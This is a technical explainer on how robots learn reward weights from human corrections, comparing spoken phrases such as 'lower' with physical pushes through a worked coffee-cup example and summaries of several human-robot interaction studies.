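Yang and colleagues get a second kind of evidence from each phrase. Someone who says "move farther from the stove" could have asked for more speed or more height instead, so the robot assumes that the improvement they chose matters more to them than the others. It samples other phrases from its collection, adds each to the shown motion, and trains the reward to rank the person's choice above all the alternatives.

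For the cup robot, choosing "lower" over "slower" would mean that the lowness weight is greater than the slowness weight, since both phrases have the same length. If the slowness weight of 0.5 is right, the lowness weight must be above 0.5. This bound is true for this person and much more informative than the half-space reading's lower limit of 0.2.

It would be false for someone with weights (0.4, 0.5, 0.3). They also want the low path and would say "lower" about the high arc, because the arc's problem is its height, but they care more about slowness. People may not mention a feature because they are already satisfied with it, and this inference treats the omission as a sign that improving the feature would matter less to them.

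The error can also spread to weights the person never mentioned. With the cup robot's weighted sum, one gradient step of size 1 on the comparison between "lower" and "slower" would reduce the slowness weight by 0.57. A comparison between "lower" and "faster" would raise it by 0.33. Sampling phrases in both directions therefore cancels only part of the error.

In simulation, a reward trained on both kinds of preference matched the simulated people's choices better overall than a reward trained on either kind alone. The simulated people chose which feature to mention based on its weight multiplied by how far the shown motion was from their ideal, so their choice of phrase depended partly on importance, as the method assumes. The simulation could not show whether real people choose their words this way.

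### How well it worked

Yang and colleagues ran their simulations in Robosuite, where an arm picked up a cube beside a bottle, and in Meta-World, where another arm pressed a button. They wrote lists of phrases for features such as height, speed and distance, and had GPT-3.5 expand them to more than 600 sentences for each environment. Although the trained model does not need a list of features, its training data came from one.

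On motions and phrases held back from training, the phrase pointed in the right direction 84.9% of the time in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, compared with 50% for guessing. When T5 was left unchanged and only the motion network was trained, accuracy fell to about 76% and 73%. This measure checks only whether the direction was broadly right and ignores magnitude. Even by this measure, about one phrase in six pointed the wrong way, and learning from one of those would move the robot's reward away from what the person asked for.

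They also tried using the phrases without learning a reward. The robot searched a fixed set of motions for the one that differed from the current motion in the way the phrase described, then asked for another phrase. The motions improved but never quite reached the best available. Each search used only the latest phrase, so the robot could go back and forth between good motions. Learning a reward avoids this because it uses all the phrases so far.

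The rival method for reward learning showed a simulated person two motions and asked which was better. The robot that learned from phrases predicted that person's preferences accurately after fewer questions and found their best motion sooner. A choice between two motions provides at most one bit of information, while a phrase also indicates what is wrong with a motion.

Ten people then taught a real six-joint arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person answered 20 questions with typed phrases and 20 by choosing between two motions, and half of them started with each method. They scored the phrase method 23.9% higher, averaged over the survey questions. It also took them 11.3% less time per question, including typing. Over the whole session, they rated the motions the robot learned with the phrase method significantly higher.

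The study compared speech with choosing between two motions, not with pushing the robot, and its instructions told participants there would be no physical contact. Much of the time saved probably came from the choice method making people watch two motions before every answer. A person who pushes a robot's arm watches only one motion and can correct it while the arm is moving, so neither percentage shows how speech would compare with pushing.

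Eight of the ten participants found choosing between two motions convenient, while six found phrases convenient. Nine found phrases time-efficient, but only one said the same of choosing. Ratings of the phrase method dropped between the fifth and tenth questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early ratings may have been too high by chance, which is plausible with so few participants.

### Choosing which motion to show

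In the 2024 version, the robot randomly picked which motions to show. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that the robot chooses them deliberately. The paper keeps the shared space and the two kinds of preference, and adds an adjustable weight on the evidence from what the person did not say. It repeats the 23.9% and 11.3% figures from the original study, so they are not a replication.

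The robot looks for the motion to ask about that should yield the most information about the reward. For each motion, it estimates how uncertain it is about the person's answer, then subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's preferences. This favors questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot cannot predict.

Turning a phrase into new weights requires a model of which phrase a person will choose. In Hirota and colleagues' model, a person is more likely to choose a phrase the better it aligns with the change from the motion they were shown to their ideal one. To keep the calculation simple, they assume that the reward is linear in the motion's embedding and that the weights and motion embeddings have a length of about 1. The ideal motion's embedding then equals the weights, because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is greatest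 when they are equal.

In the cup example, if we scale the person's weights and the motions to length 1, the largest change needed from the high arc is more lowness, so "lower" is the most likely phrase. For the skim, the largest change needed is more distance from the laptop, followed closely by more slowness. The same weights therefore predict different words for different motions, which the weighted sum in the earlier comparison could not do. The robot uses this model only to choose questions, and still trains a neural network on the answers.

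In both simulated environments, choosing the questions led to better predictions of the simulated people's preferences than using random motions. It also led to better predictions than three other ways of choosing or learning from questions. It helped less with finding the best motion, where it was slightly ahead in Meta-World and roughly equal in Robosuite.

A new study with ten people compared questions chosen by the robot with random ones on the spoon task. Survey scores were 8.31% higher on average when the robot chose. Ratings of the learned motions were also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 motions to choose from and asked 20 questions, so random selection would have shown people many of the same motions.

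## Which shows better what the person wants changed?

In the cup example, the person wants the weights to change in the direction (1, 0, 0), and the word "lower" indicates exactly that direction. The push is less accurate because it moved the weights along (0.5, 0.1, −0.3), which is about 32 degrees away (the cosine of the angle is 0.5/√0.35, or 0.845).

Even guiding the arm exactly onto the low path, the best of the three motions under the person's weights, would hardly do better. The feature difference would be (0.4, −0.1, −0.2), which is still 29 degrees off. One full update would change the weights to (0.6, 0.4, 0.1). With those weights, the planner prefers the skim over the table, by 0.67 to 0.66, so the robot would still plan a different path from the one the person showed it.

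This error comes from feature coupling. Both of the planner's lower paths are also faster and closer to the laptop than the high arc, so the person accepts more speed and less clearance to get a lower path. The update treats those side effects as things the person wanted. Someone who says "lower" doesn't have to find a path, so the word doesn't include these compromises.

### Pushing an arm with many joints

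Real pushes are also imprecise. Describing a cup's position and orientation takes six numbers, and a person pressing on one part of a seven-joint arm can't easily control all six. Losey and colleagues give the example of someone who presses the arm towards the table and accidentally tilts the coffee.

Bobu and colleagues recorded this kind of side effect. They asked 12 people to correct one thing about an arm's motion: its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Each person intervened once per run, and the robot did not learn from them. The researchers then calculated how robots with different lists of features would have interpreted the recordings. Even when a robot had no feature for what people were correcting, their pushes noticeably changed the features it did have. A robot that learned from every push would have changed weights that nobody meant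 to correct.

Undoing such changes takes extra work. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. When the robot updated every weight, it began to treat distance from the person as important, and the simulated person had to push the robot back. The person made corrections in 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when the robot updated one weight at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically, presumably because lowering the cup in that simulation didn't by itself bring it closer to the person. The cup example is harder because even a perfect push there changes several features.

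### Updating one feature at a time

Bajcsy and colleagues proposed the one-weight robot in 2018, and Losey and colleagues give the full derivation. The robot assumes that at any moment a person means to change only one feature. It works out which one, then applies the usual push update to that feature's weight alone.

To identify the feature, the robot would ideally calculate how its best path would change if each weight changed on its own. For each weight i, this gives a direction J_i that lists the expected change in every feature. A person who wants to correct weight i should push roughly along J_i, so the robot chooses the weight with the largest |J_i·ΔΦ|.

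Calculating J_i takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, so the robot updates only the weight of whichever feature the push changed most. This discards the information in J_i about how each weight affects the other features. In the cup example, raising the lowness weight enough switches the planner to the low path, so with J_i the robot would have expected some loss of clearance.

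For the original push, the simple rule updates only lowness. The squared error falls to 0.01 and the planner takes the low path. But suppose the same push had brought the cup closer to the laptop, changing that feature by −0.6 instead of −0.3. The rule would then choose the laptop:

| Feature difference | Weights updated | New weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1, −0.3) | All | (0.7, 0.6, 0.0) | 0.11 |
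| (0.5, 0.1, −0.3) | Lowness only | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.1, −0.6) | All | (0.7, 0.6, −0.3) | 0.38 |
| (0.5, 0.1, −0.6) | Laptop distance only | (0.2, 0.5, −0.3) | 0.72 |

The error in the last row is twice what it was before the push. The robot has learned nothing about lowness, and its negative laptop weight now rewards it for carrying coffee close to the laptop.

An engineer could cause the same mistake by scaling the laptop feature to vary twice as much. The original push would then register as −0.6. The rule depends on the features being equally sensitive, and Losey and colleagues normalise theirs to make them so.

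Calculating J_i properly would not always help either. In this example, lowering the laptop weight from 0.3 to 0.1 would also switch the planner to the low path, so both explanations predict the same change in the features.

The rule also fails when one push is meant to change two things. Suppose another person wants the cup lower and slower, with weights (0.7, 0.8, 0.3), and their push changes the features by (0.5, 0.3, 0). Updating every weight would give exactly the right weights. Updating only lowness would leave the slowness weight at 0.5, a squared error of 0.09. The robot applies the rule again at each time step, so the person could correct the speed with a later push, but only if that push slows the arm more than it lowers it.

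### The study of the one-feature rule

Losey and colleagues compared the two updates with 12 participants, none of whom had used the seven-joint arm before. The robot carried a cup, and its reward features were speed, distance from the table and the cup's angle. In one task, only the weight on distance from the table was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so participants had two weights to correct. Every participant did both tasks with both updates.

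The researchers showed participants the target motion and told them which update the robot was using. They did not tell participants to correct one feature at a time, although those who knew that the robot learned this way may have chosen to.

When two weights were wrong, the one-feature rule produced final weights closer in direction to the correct ones (p < 0.0001) and a path with lower regret. When only the table weight was wrong, neither measure showed a clear advantage. The rule protected the cup's angle better, but it left the final path's distance from the table further from the target than updating all the weights did (p < 0.001).

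Surprisingly, the rule did better when there were two changes to make, even though it assumes the person intends only one. Losey and colleagues suggest that it helps more as teaching gets more complex. Another possible reason is that the rule discards part of each push. When someone pressed the arm down and happened to tilt the cup more than they lowered it, the robot learned nothing about the table, whereas with the full update it still learned something. With two weights to correct, people could also correct the height and the angle separately, which suits the rule.

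In both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, for both the cup and table weights. Participants also reported less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned. But they did not spend less time pushing or use less force, and they did not feel more successful at teaching the task. The study supports the rule as a way to limit unintended learning, but it had only two weights to correct, so it can't show how often the rule would choose the wrong feature from a longer list.

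### Reading several pushes together

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* argues against treating pushes as independent, using a task in which two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. To redirect the bag, they have to move one arm, which squeezes or stretches the bag a little, then move the other to restore its shape. A robot that treats the first push as independent evidence concludes that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

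The researchers instead score the whole sequence. For each candidate set of weights, the robot adds up the reward of the path after every push, counting recent ones more, and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares this total with the highest total possible under those weights with the same number of pushes. If even the best sequence would have squeezed the bag for a moment, a brief squeeze is only weak evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag.

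Searching for the best sequence is slow, so the robot does it before the task for a limited set of candidate weights and stores the results. During the task, it only has to score the pushes it receives.

Nine people corrected the two arms, five times each, and the robot had to identify their assigned preference from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it treated the pushes as a sequence and 31% when it treated them as independent, which is no better than guessing. A third version used only the final path and scored 53%, because pushing one arm at a time never produced a path that was right throughout.

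The size of the gap depends a lot on the task, which the researchers designed so that no single push could be right. In a simpler online task, 15 people steered simulated robots with arrow keys. The final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot, but much less informative when there were two.

Comparing the push with what the person could have done instead also addresses the error from the perfect push. The full update moved the weights to (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), but someone with those weights would have pushed the arm down to the skim, if we ignore effort. A robot that checked the alternatives would find that the low path fits the person's real weights better. The 2017 method leaves out this check because it approximates the likelihood to save time, so part of the damage from coupling comes from the approximation.

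### When no feature explains the push

Both remedies assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person is correcting. Bobu and colleagues deal with the case where it doesn't. Their robot estimates how efficiently the person produced the feature change it observed. Pressing straight down lowers a cup efficiently, so if someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops slightly, they probably wanted to change something else.

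The robot finds u*, the smallest push that would have changed its features in the same way as the actual push u. It then estimates how well its features explain the person's behaviour:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can apply force, and λ is the effort penalty. For a seven-joint arm with λ = 1 and a push of size 3, β is about 5.9 if the smallest push with the same effect has size 2.9, and about 0.4 if it has size 1.

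From earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot has learned which values of β are typical of corrections it can explain. It uses them to estimate a probability p that its features explain the new push, and scales the update accordingly:

new θ = old θ + α × p × ΔΦ

This is the ordinary push update when p is close to 1, but the weights barely move when p is close to 0. Strictly, p also depends on the new weights, so the robot solves the equation numerically.

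In the recordings from the 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what they were correcting (p = 0.0017). In one illustration, a person tried to keep a cup upright, but the robot had a feature only for distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot kept changing its table weight and moved up and down erratically. When it estimated β, its path stayed smooth, but it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright because it had no weight that could represent that preference.

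Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature, because people tend to change more than one by accident. In principle, this lets the robot learn from one part of a push and discount another. If the cup robot assigned probabilities of 0.9 to lowness, 0.1 to slowness and 0.2 to laptop distance, its weights would become (0.65, 0.51, 0.24), with an error of about 0.03. This is less accurate than the one-feature rule at its best, but the robot doesn't have to choose a single feature.

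The method can still give the wrong answer when a feature the robot represents happens to change along with one it doesn't. The researchers showed this with full demonstrations rather than pushes. They asked 12 people to guide the arm of the earlier robot, which has no feature for distance from a person's body, while keeping the cup away from themselves. Some of the paths also stayed well clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence was correctly low for paths that ignored the laptop, so a wider variety of examples would help.

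### Words that leave something out

A spoken correction can avoid the compromises of a push and still mislead the robot. "Stay away" doesn't say what to stay away from, so near a table, a laptop and a person, it could refer to any of the three. "Lower" could refer to the cup, the arm's elbow or the whole path. If someone says it because the elbow is about to hit a lamp, and the robot's only height feature is for the cup, the robot will lower the cup. Pushing on the elbow at least shows which part the person means, although the robot still needs a feature for elbow height to learn the preference.

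The robot may also define a feature differently from the person. Bobu and colleagues' table feature adds up distance from the table along the whole path, so the best motion drops to the table at once and stays there. When they asked people to demonstrate a path close to the table, most lowered the arm gradually. One such demonstration left the robot uncertain about what the person wanted, but it identified the right feature from all 12 together. Similarly, a person who says "lower" may imagine a gradual descent that the robot's lowness feature does not favour.

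*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a demonstration to identify the object that a person's words leave out. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring a reward from behaviour. The system gives a language model the person's words, the path they demonstrated and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks it to explain why the two paths differ. If the person said "stay away" and their path curved around the laptop, the model should return "stay away from the laptop".

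A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene, such as the positions of the gripper, laptop, table and person, matter for the clarified instruction. During training, the system randomly changes the numbers marked irrelevant and penalises the reward model if its score changes. The reward model therefore learns to ignore coincidences, such as the robot passing close to the person in a demonstration of avoiding the laptop. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked less well, because the language model sometimes marked the wrong ones.

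To test the clarification step, the researchers removed either the object or the relation from instructions, leaving phrases such as "stay close" or "table". The system recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. It occasionally returned more than one candidate, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if any candidate matched. They also scored how well the system picked out the relevant numbers, using F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and omissions:

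| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that mattered | Share of relevant numbers marked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

The ambiguous phrases mainly made the system mark too much as relevant. Clarifying them removed many of these errors, but the robot still got better information when the person named the object from the start.

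With clear instructions, a reward model that used language without masks needed up to 4.7 times as much data to perform as well as one that used both. In the narrower clarification test, each preference involved one of three objects, so the test doesn't show whether the system could separate several preferences at once.

Hwang and colleagues pair language with complete demonstrations, not pushes. The same reasoning might work for pushes, because a push provides a similar contrast between the planned path and the corrected one. But a push covers less of the task and includes the side effects described above. QuickLAP combines speech with pushes and uses the words to select which features to learn about.

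### Words for features the robot lacks

Clarifying a phrase doesn't help if the robot has no feature for what the phrase refers to. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, changes the robot's list of features. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it writes code for a new one, in this case distance from the laptop. It then broadens the feature to cover other electronic devices and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

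FLEX uses language only to choose which features matter, and it learns their weights from demonstrations. Like Masked IRL, it has not been combined with pushes.

The researchers compared FLEX with simpler systems on seven navigation problems, using a score where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on all seven. A system that could only add features also scored 1.00 when the robot only needed to add features. When the robot had to add one feature and remove another, that system fell to 0.59, and one that could only remove features from a long list scored 0.43. A language model asked to rewrite the whole list in one step scored erratically, from 0.64 to 0.99.

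Twelve people then typed their own corrections to a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball past various objects. They rated FLEX above the add-only system for understanding their intent (p = 0.006), performing the task and avoiding unintended consequences. They also rated it above the remove-only system for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). Differences in ease of use were not significant. The researchers assigned the participants' preferences. These were sensible, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so a language model had a good chance of guessing the reason behind a correction.

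Real preferences may be less predictable, and the researchers acknowledge that FLEX struggles with personal or counterintuitive ones. Someone may worry about coffee near an old laptop but not near their phone. If FLEX broadens their complaint to all electronics, the robot will avoid the phone as well. It has learned something unintended from the person's words because the language model guessed the wrong reason for the correction.

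### Which errors can a sentence repair?

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) test the limits of spoken corrections on a different kind of robot controller, the vision-language-action policy. This is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a separate list of reward weights. The researchers ran two such policies on 90 simulated tasks and sorted the instructions that led to failures into four types.

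Misinterpreted instructions were the most common problem, accounting for 47% of failing instructions for one policy and 50% for the other. The policy typically misinterpreted a phrase about position. For example, it took "the middle bowl" to mean the one in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row on the table. Choosing the wrong object for other reasons accounted for 25% and 22%, and abandoning a task after its first step for 5% and 7%. In the remaining 23% and 22%, the policy had the right target and plan but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force.

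Their correction method could address only this last type. A person watches a failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model translates it into a direction, a rough size and a time window. The robot then adds a small offset to its movements during that window, without changing the policy.

On tasks like those in its training, retrying with these corrections rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts. On unfamiliar tasks, it rescued 33 of 328, although the researchers wrote corrections for only four of the 13 instructions with this type of failure. They then moved the base of a real arm, which made it miss its grasps. With a familiar object, the arm's successes rose from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. Successes at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, because the policy never got past the first step.

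Kwon and colleagues wrote the corrections themselves, and one person classified the failures. In simulation, they retried only failed attempts and didn't compare the results with retries without a correction, so some of the retries may have succeeded by chance. When they applied one correction to every attempt at a microwave task, it fixed five of the nine failures but caused eight of the 41 successful attempts to fail.

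The study therefore shows only which errors a sentence can correct when a robot turns it into a movement offset, not which errors words can correct in general. A person told "the other bowl" would know exactly what to change, but no offset in height or force can represent that instruction. Masked IRL and FLEX can use words that name an object because they translate those words into what the reward should depend on.

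## Which shows better how large the change should be?

In the cup example, the lowness weight should rise by 0.6. A push has a measurable size, unlike the word "lower", but that size is a distance, not a change in the reward weight. The distance may also be shorter than the person would like, because pushing takes effort.

### From centimetres to weights

How far a given push moves a weight depends on the number μ, the feature definitions and the step size α, all of which engineers choose. The original push raised the lowness weight by 0.5 with a step size of 1, but would have raised it by only 0.05 with a step size of 0.1.

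Rescaling a feature has a larger effect. Suppose an engineer measures lowness from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The same push now raises lowness by 1 instead of 0.5, and the weight rises by the same amount. That weight multiplies a feature that is also twice as large, so the push affects the robot's choices four times as much.

Losey and colleagues keep each feature between 0 and 1 at every moment, then add up the values along the path. If their planner divided the same two paths into twice as many waypoints, ΔΦ would roughly double. Their robot also updates its weights at every time step during a push, so a gentle two-second push can change them more than a firm half-second one.

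Even with these settings fixed, equal distances don't correspond to equal weight changes. Suppose a planner chooses the cup's height h, in centimetres, by making this cost as small as possible:

w × h² + (h − 40)²

Here w is the weight on staying close to the table, and 40 cm is the height the robot would choose if it ignored the table. The best height is 40/(1 + w), so a weight of 1/3 gives 30 cm, a weight of 1 gives 20 cm and a weight of 3 gives 10 cm. Lowering the cup from 30 to 20 cm requires raising w by 2/3, but lowering it another 10 cm requires raising w by 2.

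The push update would do the opposite, because the feature in this cost is squared height, which falls by 500 over the first 10 cm but by only 300 over the next 10. The robot would therefore change the weight less for the second 10 cm, even though that part needs the larger change.

A correction shows even less about the size of the change when the planner has few motions to choose from. In the cup example, someone who guides the arm exactly onto the low path has shown only that the lowness weight should rise by between 0.075 and 0.75, not that it should rise by 0.6.

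### How effort shortens a push

Suppose the cup is 30 cm above the table and the person wants it at 10 cm. They dislike being x − 10 cm away from the height they want, and they dislike moving the arm 30 − x cm to get there. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, and the preference counts three times as much as the effort, the person chooses the height x that minimises

3(x − 10)² + 1(x − 30)²

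The best height is (3×10 + 1×30)/4 = 15 cm. At that height, pushing slightly further would add as much to the effort penalty as it would take off the height penalty. The person wanted a change of 20 cm but pushed the arm only 15 cm, so the push understates the change by a quarter. These numbers are invented, but the squared effort penalty has the same form as the one in Losey and colleagues' model.

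If the robot knew the ratio was three to one, it could multiply the distance by 4/3 and recover the full 20 cm, but it usually doesn't know the ratio. A person who wanted the cup on the table, and for whom preference and effort counted equally, would also stop at 15 cm. The robot can't tell from one push whether the person wants a moderate change or wants a large one but is less willing to push.

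Losey and colleagues' update doesn't make this correction, because the effort penalty drops out of it. A robot using the exact likelihood would predict that someone who wants 10 cm will stop at 15 cm, so it could infer the right height if it knew how much effort matters to that person.

The person can also push again. If the robot adopts each corrected height as its new plan, the same calculation gives 15 cm after the first push, 11.25 cm after the second and about 10.3 cm after the third. The shortfall then matters less for the final height, but the person has to make extra pushes.

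### How far to move after "lower"

The word "lower" avoids this shortfall, since saying it takes the same effort however far the cup should move. But the robot then has to choose the size of the change itself. If it leaves the slowness and laptop weights alone, the outcome depends entirely on the step it takes along the lowness axis:

| Step after "lower" | New lowness weight | Squared error | Motion chosen |
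|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Low path |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | Low path |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | Low path |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.36 | Skim over the table |

The largest step leaves the weight as far from its true value as it was at the start, but on the other side. The resulting motion is still better for this person than the high arc, with a regret of 0.03 instead of 0.21. The three smaller steps all lead to the motion the person wants, so the person would have no reason to say anything more, even though two of those steps leave the weight wrong.

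If the planner can make finer adjustments, the robot can learn from the person's next word whether its last change was too small or too large. Suppose the robot knows only that the lowness weight is between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5 and, after each word, moves to the middle of the remaining range. The true weight is 0.8, so the person says "lower" at 0.5 and 0.75, then "higher" at 0.875 and 0.8125. The true weight must therefore be between 0.75 and 0.8125.

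Each answer halves the range. After three answers, the midpoint could still be off by 0.06. After four, it is at most about 0.03 from the true weight, so the robot needs four answers to guarantee an error below 0.05.

We can put pushes on the same scale by comparing how uncertain the robot is after each kind of correction. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the standard deviation is 0.289, and each answer halves it. A push that measures the weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the uncertainty about as much as 1.5 answers, and one with a standard deviation of 0.02 about as much as 3.9.

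These figures are illustrative and rest on generous assumptions about both kinds of correction. They assume, for example, that the person always chooses the right word, which requires telling slightly different motions apart. If one answer in ten were wrong at random, all four would be right only 66% of the time, and a single wrong answer would exclude the true weight.

The figures for the push assume that it changes only one feature, that the robot knows how to convert the distance into a weight, and that the errors average out to zero. The effort shortfall violates the last assumption. If the push falls a quarter short and the robot carries that shortfall over to the weight, it infers a rise of 0.45 when the person wanted 0.6. This error of 0.15 has the same sign every time, and it would make even the more precise push worth less than one answer.

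A push shows better how large the change should be if the robot has calibrated it for that person and task. Without calibration, a few spoken answers are safer, because each one gives a true bound on the weight however much the person minds effort.

### Learning magnitude from directions alone

Jin and colleagues show that this kind of search can work for several weights at once. If every correction is valid, the cuts never remove the true weights, and the remaining region keeps shrinking around them.

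The robot learns how large the change should be when the person's corrections switch direction. While the person keeps saying "lower", only the engineer's upper bound limits how far the weight might need to rise. The first "higher" shows that the robot has raised the weight too far. If the other weights are known, the true weight must be between the last two guesses.

With r weights, the remaining volume after k corrections is at most (1 − 1/r)^k times the original. If three weights each start between 0 and 1, the robot needs at most 18 corrections to shrink the region to the volume of a cube with sides of 0.1. If every correction halved the volume, ten would be enough. The upper limit rises quickly with more weights and wider ranges. It was 55 corrections for a simulated pendulum with four weights and 83 for a simulated arm with five.

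The proof requires the true weights to be inside the initial bounds and the planned motion to be at least locally the best one under the current guess. Every correction, or at least the average of several, must also improve the motion under the true weights. If there is more than one good way to do the task, the person must keep steering towards the same one. Someone who first steers the cup to the left of the laptop and later to the right could break this condition, even if either route would suit them.

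A small volume also doesn't guarantee that the guess is close. A region that is 1 long and about 0.03 wide in the other two directions has the same volume as the cube. If the reward is purely a weighted sum, the region can never shrink to a point, because every positive multiple of the true weights fits the same corrections. Jin and colleagues avoid this in their tests by including a goal-reaching term with a known weight, which fixes the scale. The cup robot would also need to have one of its weights fixed.

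In the pendulum simulation, the motion became correct after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20. The rival method, which adds a multiple of ΔΦ, sometimes settled on the wrong weights but still produced the correct motion. The smallest of the three correction sizes avoided the late overshoot but slowed learning.

That comparison put the rival method at a greater disadvantage than a real person would, because the simulated person made corrections of the same size throughout, even when the motion was almost right. In the effort example above, the pushes shrink from 15 cm to 3.75 cm to just under 1 cm as the cup approaches the right height. A person who adjusts their pushes like this gives the robot smaller updates when only small changes are needed.

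### What the 17 participants showed

Jin and colleagues also tested the method with 17 volunteers from an engineering college. Participants steered a two-joint arm around an obstacle in one computer game and a four-rotor drone through a gate in another. The robot wasn't given the location of the obstacle or the gate. Participants pressed keys to show which way to correct the motion, and the robot used the corrections to learn weights for its next attempt. Each participant played five rounds of each game with each method.

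| | Directions only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 97.65% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Participants using the directional method also never failed a round before they started to succeed consistently. With the rival method, participants failed an average of 0.82 rounds before that point in the arm game and 0.24 in the quadrotor game, but only the arm game difference was significant.

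One participant's round shows how far a correction can move a weight when the participant indicates only its direction, not its size. The weight on the second joint's angle could be anywhere from −3 to 3 and started at 0. One press of the left key moved it to −1.5, the midpoint of the remaining range from −3 to 0. After the participant pressed the left key once more and the down key once, the arm avoided the obstacle.

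The study is good evidence that people can teach a motion by giving directions, but weaker evidence about pushes, because participants did not touch a robot. For the rival method, they set the size of a correction by how long they held down a key, up to a maximum. A person pushing a robot arm can see and feel how far it has moved, which probably makes it easier to judge the size of the correction.

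The two methods also turned corrections into weights differently. The directional robot moved its weights to the centre of the region that remained, which allowed large early changes, while the other robot added a multiple of ΔΦ to its weights. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of ignoring a correction's size from the benefit of the centre-based search. A robot could also use a push's direction to narrow the region and its size to choose how far to move the weights within it, but neither version tried this.

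In a final test with a real quadrotor, one novice practised in the game and then used three keyboard corrections to teach the drone to fly through a gate and land on a target. During the third flight, the drone made an emergency stop near one side of the gate, but it could still learn from that attempt because the novice had already corrected it.

### What "a bit" and "much" add

A single spoken correction can give some information about magnitude as well as direction, as in "a bit lower" or "much slower". Linguists call adjectives such as "low" and "slow" gradable, because the properties they describe come in degrees, and call the words that adjust the degree *degree modifiers*. *Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis* (2019) summarises the usual classification, in which amplifiers such as "really" and "completely" move a description up the scale and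 downtoners such as "slightly" and "a bit" move it down.

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) recounts a 1959 survey in which the psychologist Norman Cliff found that such words can act as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity. His result concerned adjectives rather than requests to a robot, but it suggests that the robot could have a default step for "lower" and multiply it by one number for "a bit" and another for "much".

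In the cup example, suppose "a bit" halves the step and "much" doubles it. With a default step of 0.3, "a bit lower" raises the lowness weight to 0.35, "lower" to 0.5 and "much lower" to 0.8. With a default of 0.1, "much lower" raises it only to 0.4. The modifier helps the robot distinguish large requests from small ones, but the engineer still has to choose the default.

The multipliers may also differ between people. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* cites research on words for quantities and probabilities, in which people tended to rank the words in the same order but gave them different numbers. A robot can therefore be fairly confident that "much lower" means more than "a bit lower", but less confident that it means four times as much. It could adjust its multipliers for each person by noting how often they ask for more after a given phrase.

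Words such as "completely" imply that the scale has an end. Similarly, "all the way down" specifies where the cup should finish. The robot doesn't need a multiplier to carry out this request, but it still has to find weights that make the planner choose that height.

Robots use these distinctions to different degrees. *ExTraCT* (2024) presents a system that bends a planned path in response to a phrase. A constant of 1.0 sets the size of the bend, and the paper leaves adjusting it to the strength of the wording for future work. Yang and colleagues use fixed-length phrase embeddings, so adding "much" can do little to increase the effect. QuickLAP instead uses a language model to estimate the weight shifts.

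*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called BRIDGE that does respond to modifiers. It changes the position, speed or force of a planned motion without learning reward weights. For a plain "go slower", it halves the speed, because the researchers found that people could notice a change of that size. For "slightly slower" or "much slower", a language model chooses the factor using examples in its instructions. No single request can change the speed or force by more than a factor of three.

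BRIDGE multiplies the current speed, so the same word can change it by different amounts. At 8 cm per second, "slower" reduces the speed to 4, and another "slower" reduces it to 2. The language model's input also includes the previous exchange, so after "go faster" the model can interpret "a little bit more" as a smaller increase. A request can also apply to only part of the motion. If someone asks for double speed near their wrist, the robot moves at twice the planned speed at the wrist and about 1.6 times the planned speed 7 cm away.

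Eighteen adults aged 74 to 90 tried BRIDGE in three tasks. When it fed them applesauce, they raised its speed to an average of three to four times the starting speed, which the researchers had set low on purpose. One default change would not have been enough, but people could reach a comfortable speed by asking again or using stronger wording. The study tested whether they could get the motion they wanted, not whether the factors matched what they meant by "slightly" or "much".

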